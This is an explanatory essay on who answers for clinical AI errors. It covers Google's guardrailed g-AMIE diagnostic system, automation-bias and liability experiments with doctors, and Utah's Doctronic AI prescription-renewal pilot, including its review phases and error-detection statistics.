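A stated reason can justify a decision or help locate a fault, though both sides tend to treat reasons as having only one use. Its origin hardly matters for justification. If the software's stated reasons are that the INR is below target and that the patient takes no interacting drugs, the nurse practitioner can check both claims and adopt them as her own reasons. A call to the pharmacy would have shown her that the second claim was false, whether or not it was the model's real reason. But to help locate a fault, the stated reason has to be the real one. A model that raised the dose because of the INR needs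 a different repair from one that raised it because an earlier note said "needs more warfarin".

The clinic could investigate the second kind of question without trusting the model's account. It could run the same model version on the same record with the note removed, repeat this a few dozen times to allow for random variation, and see whether the recommendation changed. This would apply the researchers' causal test to one patient. The clinic would need to have kept the exact input and still have access to the exact model, and many clinics that rent a model from an outside company may have neither.

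### A governed record of the patient's state

Pissarra and Souza (2026), in *Generated Context versus Governed State*, propose keeping a permanent, versioned record of what the system takes to be true about the patient, separate from the documents that support it. They object that a language model assembles its picture of a patient afresh for each question, from whatever text it receives. The picture then disappears, so nobody can query it, correct it or find out how it changed.

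Their central idea is to use two clocks. One, $t$, is the time at which something was true of the patient. The other, $\tau$, is the time at which the system knew about it. The system's belief is then

$$b_\tau(x_t)=P\bigl(X_t=x\mid E_{\le\tau},A_{\le\tau}\bigr)$$

Here $X_t$ is the patient's true condition at time $t$, while $E_{\le\tau}$ and $A_{\le\tau}$ are the evidence and treatments the system knew about by time $\tau$.

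Suppose the warfarin patient started her antibiotic on a Monday, the model proposed the higher dose on Wednesday, and the antibiotic prescription reached the clinic's record the following week. An ordinary drug list would now show an antibiotic that began on Monday, which would make the nurse practitioner look careless. If the system stored both when the patient took each drug and when that information was recorded, a reviewer could see that Wednesday's record showed no antibiotic, and compare it with what the record showed a week later for the same Wednesday. Corrections would add new entries and never overwrite old ones. The record would also distinguish "no antibiotic on file" from "the patient confirmed that she takes no antibiotic", which might have prompted someone to ask her.

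Besides this ledger of evidence and the separate record of beliefs, Pissarra and Souza require a model of how observations come about, since doctors order tests for a reason and a missing result doesn't mean a normal one. They also require a label on each claim for the kind of causal statement it makes. They offer these four things as a standard for auditing a system, with stricter requirements when the record feeds clinical decisions or forecasts. They don't claim that accountability is impossible without them.

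The proposal reports no empirical result, and its authors' company, MyndwareMed, builds systems of this kind. It leaves open whether answers about a patient would be more consistent if they came from such a record than from a model that reads the whole chart. Keeping beliefs up to date would also take work, because someone has to decide which of two conflicting drug lists is right. The record covers only the system's beliefs. If a language model reads it and proposes a dose, the step from belief to dose is as hard to explain as before, although a reviewer could rerun that step on exactly the same input.

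## A medical AI barred from giving advice, and the doctor who signs

A doctor who can't tell why a model proposed something can still check the proposal before it reaches the patient. In July 2025 Google published a test of a system designed around that check. The system interviews a patient by text but is not allowed to tell her what is wrong or what to do. It then drafts a diagnosis, a plan and a message to her, and a doctor edits the drafts and decides whether to send the message.

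Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, call the system guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE, after the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, Google's research system for medical conversations. g-AMIE is barred from giving advice because diagnosing and treating individual patients is legally regulated work for licensed professionals. Its design leaves those decisions, and accountability for them, with the doctor who signs.

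### How Google enforced the ban

The ban covers "individualized medical advice", which means a diagnosis or a recommendation about treatment, tests, referrals or lifestyle that is tailored to the patient. If the warfarin patient wrote to g-AMIE about new bruises, it could ask when they appeared and whether she had started any other drugs, but it could not tell her that her blood was probably too thin or that she needed an INR test.

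Google put this rule in two places, the system prompt and an output check. The model that talks to the patient has instructions not to give advice. It takes a general history, asks questions to test a provisional list of diagnoses, and ends with a summary that the patient can correct. For much of the conversation, the model therefore works from a list of diagnoses that it must not reveal, even though the patient is often worried and wants to know. A "guardrail agent" checks each reply before it goes out and rewrites any advice it finds. It gets at most three attempts per reply, to limit the patient's wait.

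The guardrail agent uses the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with different instructions. Its prompt contains the definition of advice and 11 labelled examples. To test it, the team had three medical students label 1,309 turns from 100 older AMIE conversations. The students agreed on 80 per cent of the turns. The team used the labels from the two students who agreed with each other most often as the standard, and the guardrail agent matched them on 96 per cent of the turns not among its examples.

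That is less reassuring over a whole conversation, which averaged 13 labelled turns. If the errors were independent, about four in ten conversations would contain at least one misjudged turn. Some of these would be false alarms, which would only cause an unnecessary rewrite. The talking agent also tries to avoid advice, so advice should reach patients far less often than that. But the test was probably easier without the student who disagreed most.

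After the interview, another part of the system writes a SOAP note, a standard medical format with sections for what the patient reports (subjective), measurements (objective), the likely diagnoses (assessment) and the plan. It then drafts a message to the patient. The doctor sees both beside the full transcript, on a screen that Google designed with ten physicians, and can edit them before either sending the message or requesting a follow-up consultation. This part of the rule is much stricter than the ban on advice in conversation, because the message isn't sent until a doctor authorises it.

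### The comparison with clinicians

Vedadi and colleagues gave two groups of American clinicians the same task and the same ban. One group had 20 primary-care doctors with a median of 4.5 years' experience. The other had 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants, who were somewhat more experienced. Actors played patients in 60 invented cases, performing each case once for g-AMIE and once for each group. The actors knew not to expect a diagnosis, but their scripts still told them to raise concerns and ask questions.

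Twenty more senior doctors then reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them, under instructions to act as if they would be responsible for the outcome. Another 19 independent doctors rated the conversations, the notes before and after editing, and the reviewers' decisions. These raters had the correct diagnosis for each case and a list of ten "red flag" points that an examiner would want the interview to cover.

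| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary-care doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations that kept to the ban | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Consultations that definitely contained advice | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| Red-flag points covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Leading diagnosis correct (scored by a judge model) | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
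| Overall result after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

Raters found no medical advice in 54 of g-AMIE's 60 consultations, and possible but not definite advice in the other six. With only 60 cases, the true compliance rate could be from about 80 to 95 per cent. Stutz and Harris (2025) add in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* that only one person rated each case, although raters in earlier work had often disagreed about what counts as advice. In one borderline case, g-AMIE suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of her blood pressure. When an actor asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE declined to discuss specific possibilities.

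The clinicians' lower scores are weak evidence of how well they do their ordinary work. Nobody had trained them to interview patients by text while withholding their conclusions, and medical schools teach doctors to connect each question to a possible diagnosis. One doctor broke the ban by telling a pregnant patient who took epilepsy drugs that she would order a blood test, because the dose might need adjusting. Many patients would call that good care. Vedadi and colleagues repeatedly warn readers not to treat the results as a ranking of people against software. They all work for Google's parent company, Alphabet, which paid for the study.

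The definition of advice also has no exception for emergencies. A patient who describes the start of a stroke needs to be told at once to call an ambulance, which is a recommendation tailored to her. If she has to wait for a doctor to open the file, she could miss the chance to be treated. Some of the reviewing doctors wanted more options than their two buttons, including a way to telephone the patient or send an ambulance.

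Doctors reviewed a g-AMIE case in about 60 per cent of the time that doctors in an earlier AMIE study needed for a full text consultation. The comparison is rough, because the studies used different doctors and neither group was treating real patients. Reviews of g-AMIE's notes took slightly longer than reviews of the clinicians' notes, probably because g-AMIE wrote much more.

### What the reviewers' edits achieved

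The signature is a real check only if the reviewers improve the drafts, and they mostly didn't improve g-AMIE's diagnoses. Their edits made the diagnosis better in 4 of the 60 cases, left its quality unchanged in 43 and made it worse in 13 (counts calculated from the published percentages). Edits improved the diagnosis in 12 cases when doctors had written the notes and in 10 when nurse practitioners and physician assistants had. Those notes had more room for improvement, and Vedadi and colleagues suggest that part of the difference is regression to the mean (very good and very bad first drafts both tend to move towards the average).

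The independent raters approved of the reviewer's final decision in only half of the g-AMIE cases. In 43.3 per cent they thought the reviewer had not edited the message properly, and in 6.7 per cent they had too little information to decide. The reviewers may still have been right, since careful doctors often disagree about a single answer, as the rubric studies found. Edits also improved follow-up plans, and the team found that reviewers consistently corrected invented or misremembered details. One g-AMIE note left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and, as a result, treated gallbladder inflammation as less likely, an error that a reviewer could catch by reading the transcript.

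A question that g-AMIE never asked is harder to catch. The system missed more than a third of the red-flag points, although even a good clinician would not cover every one. If it had not asked the warfarin patient about new drugs, the transcript would contain no false statements. The doctor would have to notice the gap unaided after reading a long note, and the seven reviewers Google interviewed already found the editing mentally demanding.

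The study did not measure how often a reviewer stops a dangerous plan. Measuring that would require notes with known mistakes in them. In this study, no patient could come to harm if a reviewer missed a mistake.

### AMIE with real patients

The main study of AMIE in a working clinic did not bar it from giving advice. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 adults who talked to a newer version by text up to five days before an urgent-care appointment in Boston. At the end of the conversation, AMIE told them what their condition might be, as something to discuss with the doctor.

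A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it on any of four grounds, including potential clinical harm, but no conversation was stopped. Because the analysis covered only 98 patients, the true rate for similar patients could be as high as 3 or 4 stops per 100 conversations. Staff had already judged that these patients did not need emergency care, and the clinic had excluded known pregnancies and mental-health complaints. The preprint describes three occasions when the supervisor spoke up, once because AMIE treated a past operation as upcoming. *The Lancet* published the study in October 2026 (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*). TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports the published version's count as one hallucination and five clinical clarifications.

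Live supervision occupies a doctor for the whole conversation, which g-AMIE's delayed review is meant to avoid. The Boston study, however, gives some idea of how delayed review might go in a busy clinic. The doctors who later saw the patients were supposed to receive AMIE's summary and transcript beforehand. Of the 60 who returned a survey about a visit, 16 said they had not had a chance to look at either. This did little harm in Boston because those doctors then questioned and examined the patients themselves, whereas in g-AMIE's workflow the doctor's only check is reading the file.

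AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included the eventual diagnosis, or something very close, in 88 of 98 cases. Its first choice was right in only 55, so a doctor who skimmed the list and approved the top diagnosis would have been wrong 44 per cent of the time. These results are respectable for a text conversation with no examination or tests. Blinded raters found no significant difference between AMIE and the doctors in the quality of their diagnoses or the safety of their plans, though the doctors' plans were more practical and better value.

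Google also switched the underlying model halfway through from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become slow. A useful log of these conversations would therefore have to include the model version.

Schaekermann and Chen (2026), in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, announced a stronger test, a randomised trial with the American provider Included Health that would compare Google's AI with standard online care. Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli (2026) describe a longer-term plan for an "AI co-clinician" that would still work under a physician's authority.

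### Doctors who accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there are good reasons to doubt it. Ihsan Qazi and co-authors tested for it in a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 doctors had all taken a course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half received correct advice throughout, while the others received advice with deliberate errors in three cases.

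Doctors given correct advice scored 84.9 per cent, and those given errors in three cases scored 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the whole difference came from those three cases, scores on them were about 28 points lower. No group worked without AI, so the figure includes both the harm of bad advice and the lack of good advice. A doctor who ignored ChatGPT might also have scored below the first group.

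Experience seems to protect doctors only partly from an AI system's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and co-authors had 27 radiologists grade breast X-rays alongside a grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The very experienced radiologists were right 82 per cent of the time when that grade was correct and 46 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The inexperienced ones fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

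These experiments included far more planted errors than a hospital would tolerate in a real product, so the rates don't carry over directly. But rarer errors could be harder to catch, because a doctor who has approved 200 good notes in a row has less reason to read the next one closely.

The wider literature is more favourable to doctors working with AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and found positive results in 121. Most concerned diagnosis and short-term measures such as accuracy. The studies often discussed accountability but rarely tested it. Of the 57 that measured trust, 41 relied mainly on users' own reports, which don't show whether users would catch a mistake. Explanations did not always help. Of 53 studies that looked at explanations or displays of uncertainty, 22 found that the format mattered, with some formats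 adding mental effort or encouraging over-reliance.

Strong and colleagues also cite an analysis of 52 studies, which found that AI could improve clinicians' performance, but that a clinician working with AI seldom did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. This is consistent with the g-AMIE result, in which a doctor's review made the final diagnosis slightly worse. That result is a problem for anyone who wants the doctor's signature to provide safety as well as accountability.

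### Telling doctors who is responsible

Doctors who check poorly might check harder if they are told plainly that they will answer for the result. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) tested this idea on licensed hospital doctors recruited through a Chinese online platform. They randomised 105 doctors and excluded nine who failed attention checks, leaving 24 in each of four groups.

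Every doctor diagnosed ten written cases from the question bank of China's medical licensing exam, half easy and half difficult. For each case, they gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and rationale. If the two diagnoses differed, they could revise their own. The control group saw no statement about responsibility. The other groups saw a statement at the start about how clinicians and the AI's developers divided responsibility, and prompts during the cases reinforced it. In one group, clinicians bore full responsibility, and in another they shared it equally with the developers. In the "dynamic" group, reminders of accountability appeared specifically when the doctor and the AI disagreed.

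| Responsibility | Correct final diagnoses | Difference from control, in points (95% interval) | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No statement (control) | 59.2% | – | 0.150 |
| Full | 59.6% | +0.4 (−8.9 to +9.8) | 0.193 |
| Equal | 49.6% | −9.6 (−19.9 to +0.7) | 0.383 |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | +12.5 (+4.3 to +20.7) | 0.040 |

Telling doctors they alone were responsible made no detectable difference, although the confidence interval is wide enough to include a useful gain. Telling them responsibility was equal left them badly overconfident and may have made them less accurate. Reminding them at the moment of disagreement led to more than one extra correct diagnosis in every ten.

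Liu and Wu define the gap in the last column as the absolute difference between confidence and correctness. The figures make more sense as average confidence minus average accuracy than as an average of the gaps in single cases. The dynamic group was wrong in 28 per cent of its cases, so a case-by-case average of 0.040 would require those doctors to report almost no confidence in nearly every wrong answer, which is implausible. If the gap is instead the difference between the two averages, the doctors who shared responsibility equally were about 88 per cent confident and 50 per cent correct.

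The usual explanation would be diffusion of responsibility, in which people make less effort when someone else is also responsible. Liu and Wu think this is plausible but did not measure how responsible anyone felt. No patient or licence was at stake, and the doctors knew which arrangement they were under. The dynamic group's advantage may also have little to do with responsibility, since a reminder to reconsider whenever two opinions differ might work as well without mentioning who is accountable.

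Liu and Wu give no separate results for cases where GPT-5.2 was wrong, so it is also unclear whether the reminders helped doctors resist bad advice. A model of that generation would probably get most licensing-exam cases right, and the dynamic group changed its answers more often than the control group, so much of its gain could have come from accepting good advice. But the equal group also changed its answers more often and did worse, which is hard to explain if the advice was usually good.

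The method would not fit g-AMIE as Google built it. The reminder works only if the doctor has already committed to a diagnosis that can conflict with the AI's, but g-AMIE gives the doctor a file that already contains the AI's diagnosis. Google could hide the AI's assessment until the doctor had read the transcript and entered a diagnosis, though this would save less time. Even then, no reminder would appear when the doctor and the AI made the same mistake.

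### How mock jurors judge the doctor

A doctor deciding whether to overrule a model may also think about how the decision would look in court. Michael Bernstein and co-authors studied this in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). They gave 1,334 American adults a short account of a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer and was being sued. The accounts varied in what an AI system had found. These are the shares who sided with the patient:

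| What the AI found | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it, but the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |

A radiologist who missed a problem gained little or no protection from an AI that had missed it too. Jurors were considerably more likely to side with the patient if the radiologist had overruled an AI that was right. Telling jurors how often the AI's alarms were false weakened this effect, cutting the share who sided with the patient from 72.9 to 48.8 per cent in the brain-bleed case, but only from 78.7 to 73.1 per cent in the cancer case.

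*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), an earlier experiment by Kevin Tobia and co-authors, also varied the treatment. When the AI recommended standard care, the 2,000 mock jurors judged the doctor more leniently for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, they showed no similar leniency towards a doctor who rejected the advice and provided standard care.

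Jurors who read a page of text and already know that the patient was harmed are a poor model of a trial with expert witnesses, and in England judges, not juries, decide medical negligence claims. But if doctors expect to be judged this way, the safest course when in doubt is usually to sign. Legal pressure would then reinforce automation bias instead of correcting it.

### The dispute over who should answer

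The argument for keeping a licensed professional answerable is that it gives the patient someone to turn to. A doctor can explain the decision to her, whereas the developer has never met her. A board can question the doctor and withdraw a licence, and an insurer can pay. Doctors already sign for work done by nurse practitioners, physician assistants and trainees, and Vedadi and colleagues modelled g-AMIE's review on those arrangements. Their design also gives the reviewer the entire conversation and an explicit choice not to send the advice, neither of which the warfarin patient's nurse practitioner had.

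The comparison with supervising staff is weaker than it looks. A supervisor can ask a nurse practitioner why she ruled something out, learns over months where she tends to go wrong, and works with someone who could lose her own licence. The doctor reviewing g-AMIE gets a fixed note and cannot question the system that wrote it. The Boston study also shows that such a system can change partway through the work.

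In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (2024), Tom Lawton and co-authors argue that this kind of arrangement is unfair to doctors. In the usual design, the clinician only sense-checks the software's recommendation, with little understanding of how it was produced and little practical control over it, but remains legally accountable for the decision. Blame for a software fault therefore tends to fall on the clinician, who is the person least able to find the fault.

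Doctors may be liable both for relying on a wrong AI recommendation and for failing to use an accurate tool that was available, according to legal scholarship cited in *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care* (Aiersilan, 2026). In June 2026 the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims and complaints, warned that British doctors may bear liability for errors made by AI. State-backed schemes pay most negligence damages for National Health Service work in England, so doctors there face less personal risk from damages than from an investigation by the General Medical Council, which can strike them off. Doctors in private practice also need their own cover for damages.

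Aiersilan would treat the doctor and the AI as a single responsible unit, with an interface that makes the doctor justify agreeing or disagreeing with the AI. The interface is sensible and resembles what worked in Liu and Wu's experiment. Treating the two as one unit resolves little, because the program faces no consequences and the doctor would in practice still answer for both. Aiersilan also proposes hospital rules that protect clinicians from liability when they critically overrule a flawed recommendation. This is more useful because it would directly counter the incentive in the mock-juror studies.

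The reviewing doctor's accountability should depend on whether a careful doctor, with the time and records the clinic provided, could have caught the error. Whether the doctor can inspect the model matters less than both sides suggest, because seeing its weights would not help a reviewer. A careful doctor could notice that a symptom in the transcript is missing from the note, so it is fair to hold the reviewer accountable for that error. For a question that was never asked, accountability depends on how obvious the gap was. If the clinic allowed two minutes per file, much of the blame belongs to the clinic. The developer is accountable for errors that no reasonable review could catch, although how far a patient can recover damages from a producer depends on product law.

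Courts already consider roughly this question in ordinary negligence cases, when they compare the doctor with a reasonable colleague. But nobody has measured what a reasonable colleague catches when reviewing AI notes. The answer also matters to regulators who let companies reduce physician review in phases, as Utah does for AI prescriptions. A hospital could measure it by adding a few invented cases with known errors to its doctors' review queues each month, without telling them which cases are invented. Airports test baggage screeners in much the same way, by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray display. If the doctors caught nearly all of the errors, the hospital could fairly hold them responsible for the notes they sign. If they missed half, the hospital would find out before the problem came up in a patient's lawsuit.

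## Utah's trials of AI prescriptions

In January 2026 Utah announced that an AI system would renew prescriptions for people in the state. Doctors would approve every renewal at first and eventually check only a sample. The system belongs to Doctronic, a company that runs a free medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. In its news release, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce called Doctronic the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills.

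The arrangement is based on a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract under which the state does not enforce specified rules against a company that meets set conditions. Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to negotiate these contracts. The agency that regulates the field must also sign. For Doctronic, that was the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses Utah's doctors.

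### The rules Utah set aside

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), is still labelled a draft, but all three parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025. For 12 months, Doctronic's AI may authorise renewals without a licence, which would otherwise be unlawful practice. It is also exempt from some of Utah's telehealth rules, provided it follows the workflow in the contract. The division will not discipline a doctor whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber. All other laws still apply, including privacy law and the patient's right to sue. The office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

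The AI may only renew existing prescriptions, for 30, 60 or 90 days, and cannot start a drug or change a dose. The agreed list has 192 drugs, from vitamins to blood thinners, and leaves out controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics. The office says the list also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but this is only partly true. The list includes metformin, levothyroxine and spironolactone, for which doctors normally check kidney function, thyroid hormone and potassium, respectively.

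The agreement's other limits are less exact than the drug list. The AI must hand a case to a doctor when the case's complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", but the agreement does not state the thresholds.

### One request for a renewal

Warfarin is not on the list, so the patient who had the bleed could not have used this service. But the list does include apixaban, a newer drug that also prevents clots. Suppose another woman takes apixaban for an irregular heartbeat and has no refills left. For two weeks she has also been taking ibuprofen for a sore knee. Her request would go roughly like this:

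1. She opens a free account. Before discussing her prescription, Doctronic must disclose that she is dealing with AI, how it will use her data, and how she can complain to the state.
2. An outside service confirms her identity, and she photographs her pill bottle. The software reads the label and matches the name on it to hers.
3. The software looks her up in Surescripts, a network with records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it escalates the case.
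4. The AI asks why she takes apixaban and whether it is working, then about side effects, allergies, recent illness, blood tests and everything else she takes.
5. If the answers raise no concern, the AI recommends renewal. In the first phase, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews the recommendation before the pharmacy receives it. She can ask for a doctor at any point.
6. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

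In January the service cost $4 per renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

Ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely in someone who takes apixaban. She bought the ibuprofen without a prescription, so Surescripts has no record of it, and the fourth step is the main chance to catch it. If she doesn't think of a supermarket painkiller as a medicine, the AI and the reviewing doctor will both have a reassuring history that leaves it out.

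In May 2026 the office proposed stricter rules for drugs like apixaban in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Before each refill, the AI would have to ask specifically about bleeding, recent or planned procedures, and newly started drugs such as ibuprofen and aspirin. Any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. The first refill would last only 30 days, and the patient would have to see a doctor at about day 90. The memorandum also proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and the office has since removed it along with butalbital, a sedative found in some headache pills. Its published summary of contract changes does not include the new questions, though its slides for the medical board mention clarified processes for certain drugs.

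Doctronic promised in its proposal to log every decision point. If the woman bled, a reviewer could see whether the AI had asked about painkillers and what she had answered. She might have more trouble finding this out herself, because the agreement exempts the AI from Utah's rule that telehealth providers keep medical records and make them available to patients. Federal law may still give her access. The agreement also doesn't require Doctronic to notify the doctor who first prescribed the drug.

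### The five-month results

The state published results from the first five months in May. For every 1,000 requests, the percentages work out as follows:

| What the AI did | What the doctors concluded | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (72%) | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| | First doctor wanted more information, second doctor would have renewed | 43 |
| | Neither would renew without more information | 22 |
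| Escalated to a doctor (28%) | Escalation was justified | 193 |
| | Escalation was overly cautious | 87 |

Reports give two figures for how often doctors agreed with the AI's recommendations to renew prescriptions, 91 per cent and 97 per cent. The first doctor to review each recommendation agreed in 91 per cent of cases. In the other 9 per cent, that doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second doctor then reviewed those cases and usually agreed with the renewal. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) correctly describes the 97 per cent figure as the share of cases in which at least one of two physicians agreed.

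The 91 per cent is the better measure of agreement. Under an "at least one of two" rule, two reviewers who each tossed a coin would approve 75 per cent of renewals. The second review could also turn a disagreement with the AI into an agreement, but there is no report of a second doctor checking the renewals that the first had approved. Some second doctors would presumably have wanted more information about those.

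The first doctor agreed with the AI on about 85 per cent of all requests, including those it escalated. If "overly cautious" means that the doctor would have renewed the prescription, a program that recommended renewal for everyone would have matched the doctors about 74 per cent of the time. The AI therefore distinguished some doubtful cases from simple ones, but most of its agreement with doctors came from requests that were easy to approve.

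Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and it calls the sample small. The published accounts give percentages without a number of cases, so readers can't calculate the uncertainty around the 91 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 82 to 96 per cent if there were 100 requests, and from about 89 to 93 per cent if there were 1,000.

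The office has started an independent evaluation, which will include checking the data that Doctronic reported, but the May figures predate any results from it. The office also reports, in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. To measure that fairly, two doctors would have to review the same ordinary cases independently. The second reviews that Fierce Healthcare describes covered only disputed cases, and in those cases the two doctors usually disagreed.

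About three months into the pilot, the office reported on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it knew of no serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with doctors as none, minor or minor-to-moderate. An outside security test found potential weaknesses under deliberate attack, but the office thought these weaknesses were unlikely to harm ordinary users.

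### What the phases can detect

Under the original agreement, doctors would review every renewal decision before it took effect for the first 250 patients and after it took effect for the next 1,000. They would then review 5 to 10 per cent of decisions each month. The office has since changed the first threshold, so Doctronic's drugs now move to the next stage in groups, each after 250 filled prescriptions and with the office's approval. If the groups match the nine classes in the agreed list, doctors will review at least 2,250 renewals before they take effect, instead of 250.

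Suppose a group reaches 250 renewals with no serious error. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 250 cases this gives 3/250, or 1.2 per cent. A system with that error rate would make 120 serious errors in 10,000 renewals, but would have a 5 per cent chance of making none in its first 250. If the next 1,000 cases also had no serious errors, the limit would fall to about 0.24 per cent.

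This assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error, which is unlikely given how often doctors accept wrong advice from software. If reviewers catch a share $s$ of the errors, the limit becomes $3/(ns)$. If they catch half, 250 cases with no recorded serious errors are compatible with a true rate of 2.4 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that later patients resemble the earlier ones. The blood-thinner group contains five drugs, including aspirin. If only 30 of the group's 250 renewals were for apixaban, and none of those 30 contained an error, the true error rate for apixaban could still be nearly 10 per cent.

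Changes to the software cause a similar problem. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how many escalations were overly cautious. That would spare patients unnecessary appointments. But the newly approved cases would be of a kind that the earlier version escalated, so the earlier reviews would provide little evidence about them. A fair test would restart the count after any such change.

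In the last phase, a 10 per cent sample misses 90 per cent of errors on average. Suppose the AI renews 2,000 prescriptions a month and makes a serious error in one of every 1,000. Reviewers would see two or three of the 24 errors in a year, and in a typical month with two errors, they would have an 81 per cent chance of seeing neither. They would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error only after the AI had made 29, or 59 with a 5 per cent sample.

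Complaints and pharmacists would reveal some of the rest. Doctronic must report any harm it becomes aware of, but a patient with a bleed goes to a hospital, which may not know that an AI renewed her prescription. The office could learn more from the same number of reviews by checking every blood-thinner renewal and very few vitamin D renewals.

### Agreement with doctors and safety

A high agreement rate shows that the AI and the doctors reach similar conclusions from the same information. In the Utah reviews, the AI had gathered that information. If it misses a patient's ibuprofen use, the doctor approves the renewal without knowing about it, and the case counts as agreement.

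The evidence from before the launch had a similar weakness. Doctronic's proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the company's AI matched the clinician's treatment plan in 99.2 per cent of cases and the clinician's leading diagnosis in 81 per cent. The company's founders co-wrote the study. It also covered new complaints, and treating those is a different task from deciding whether a long-term drug is still suitable.

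The office's May memorandum addresses the problem of missing information. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient collected, while a full health record also contains test results, blood pressure, new diagnoses and notes on why a doctor stopped a drug. The office argues that many ordinary renewals also happen without such a record. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill, often for 30 days, without the prescriber's approval, and clinicians covering for a colleague often approve requests from a queue after little individual review. The office accepts that the comparison is imperfect, because a pharmacist may know the patient and a full record matters most in long-term illness.

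Requiring a health record or video appointment for every patient would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. The memorandum cites an estimate that 22 per cent of Utah adults have no primary-care provider. The office therefore recommended that Doctronic ask each patient to share a health record or accept a free video appointment, and note the reason if the patient declines both.

This is a sensible compromise for a cholesterol drug that someone has taken for years, but it is less convincing for riskier drugs. The office argues that the list already excludes the drugs for which a record matters most. Yet the list includes apixaban and chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, and the same memorandum proposes requiring current laboratory results for both.

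Patient outcomes would be better evidence of safety. Researchers could compare rates of bleeding, hospital admission and missed doses between people who renewed prescriptions through Doctronic and similar people who renewed them in the usual way. The office acknowledges that people who choose an AI service may differ from those who don't, so a randomised trial would provide stronger evidence. The same data would also show the benefits, for which the office said in the spring that it did not yet have robust evidence.

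### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill needs a clinical decision about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who renew without that decision may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

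The state refused the next day. The heads of the office and the licensing division replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They also reminded the board that its role is advisory and objected that it had written the letter outside a public meeting.

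This answers the worry about current patients, since a service in which a doctor reviews each renewal isn't obviously worse than an ordinary refill queue. It does little to answer the board's main objection, which is to renewals that no doctor assesses, because the later phases are meant to test those renewals. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), dated 13 May, raised the same point about review becoming "episodic rather than continuous". In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

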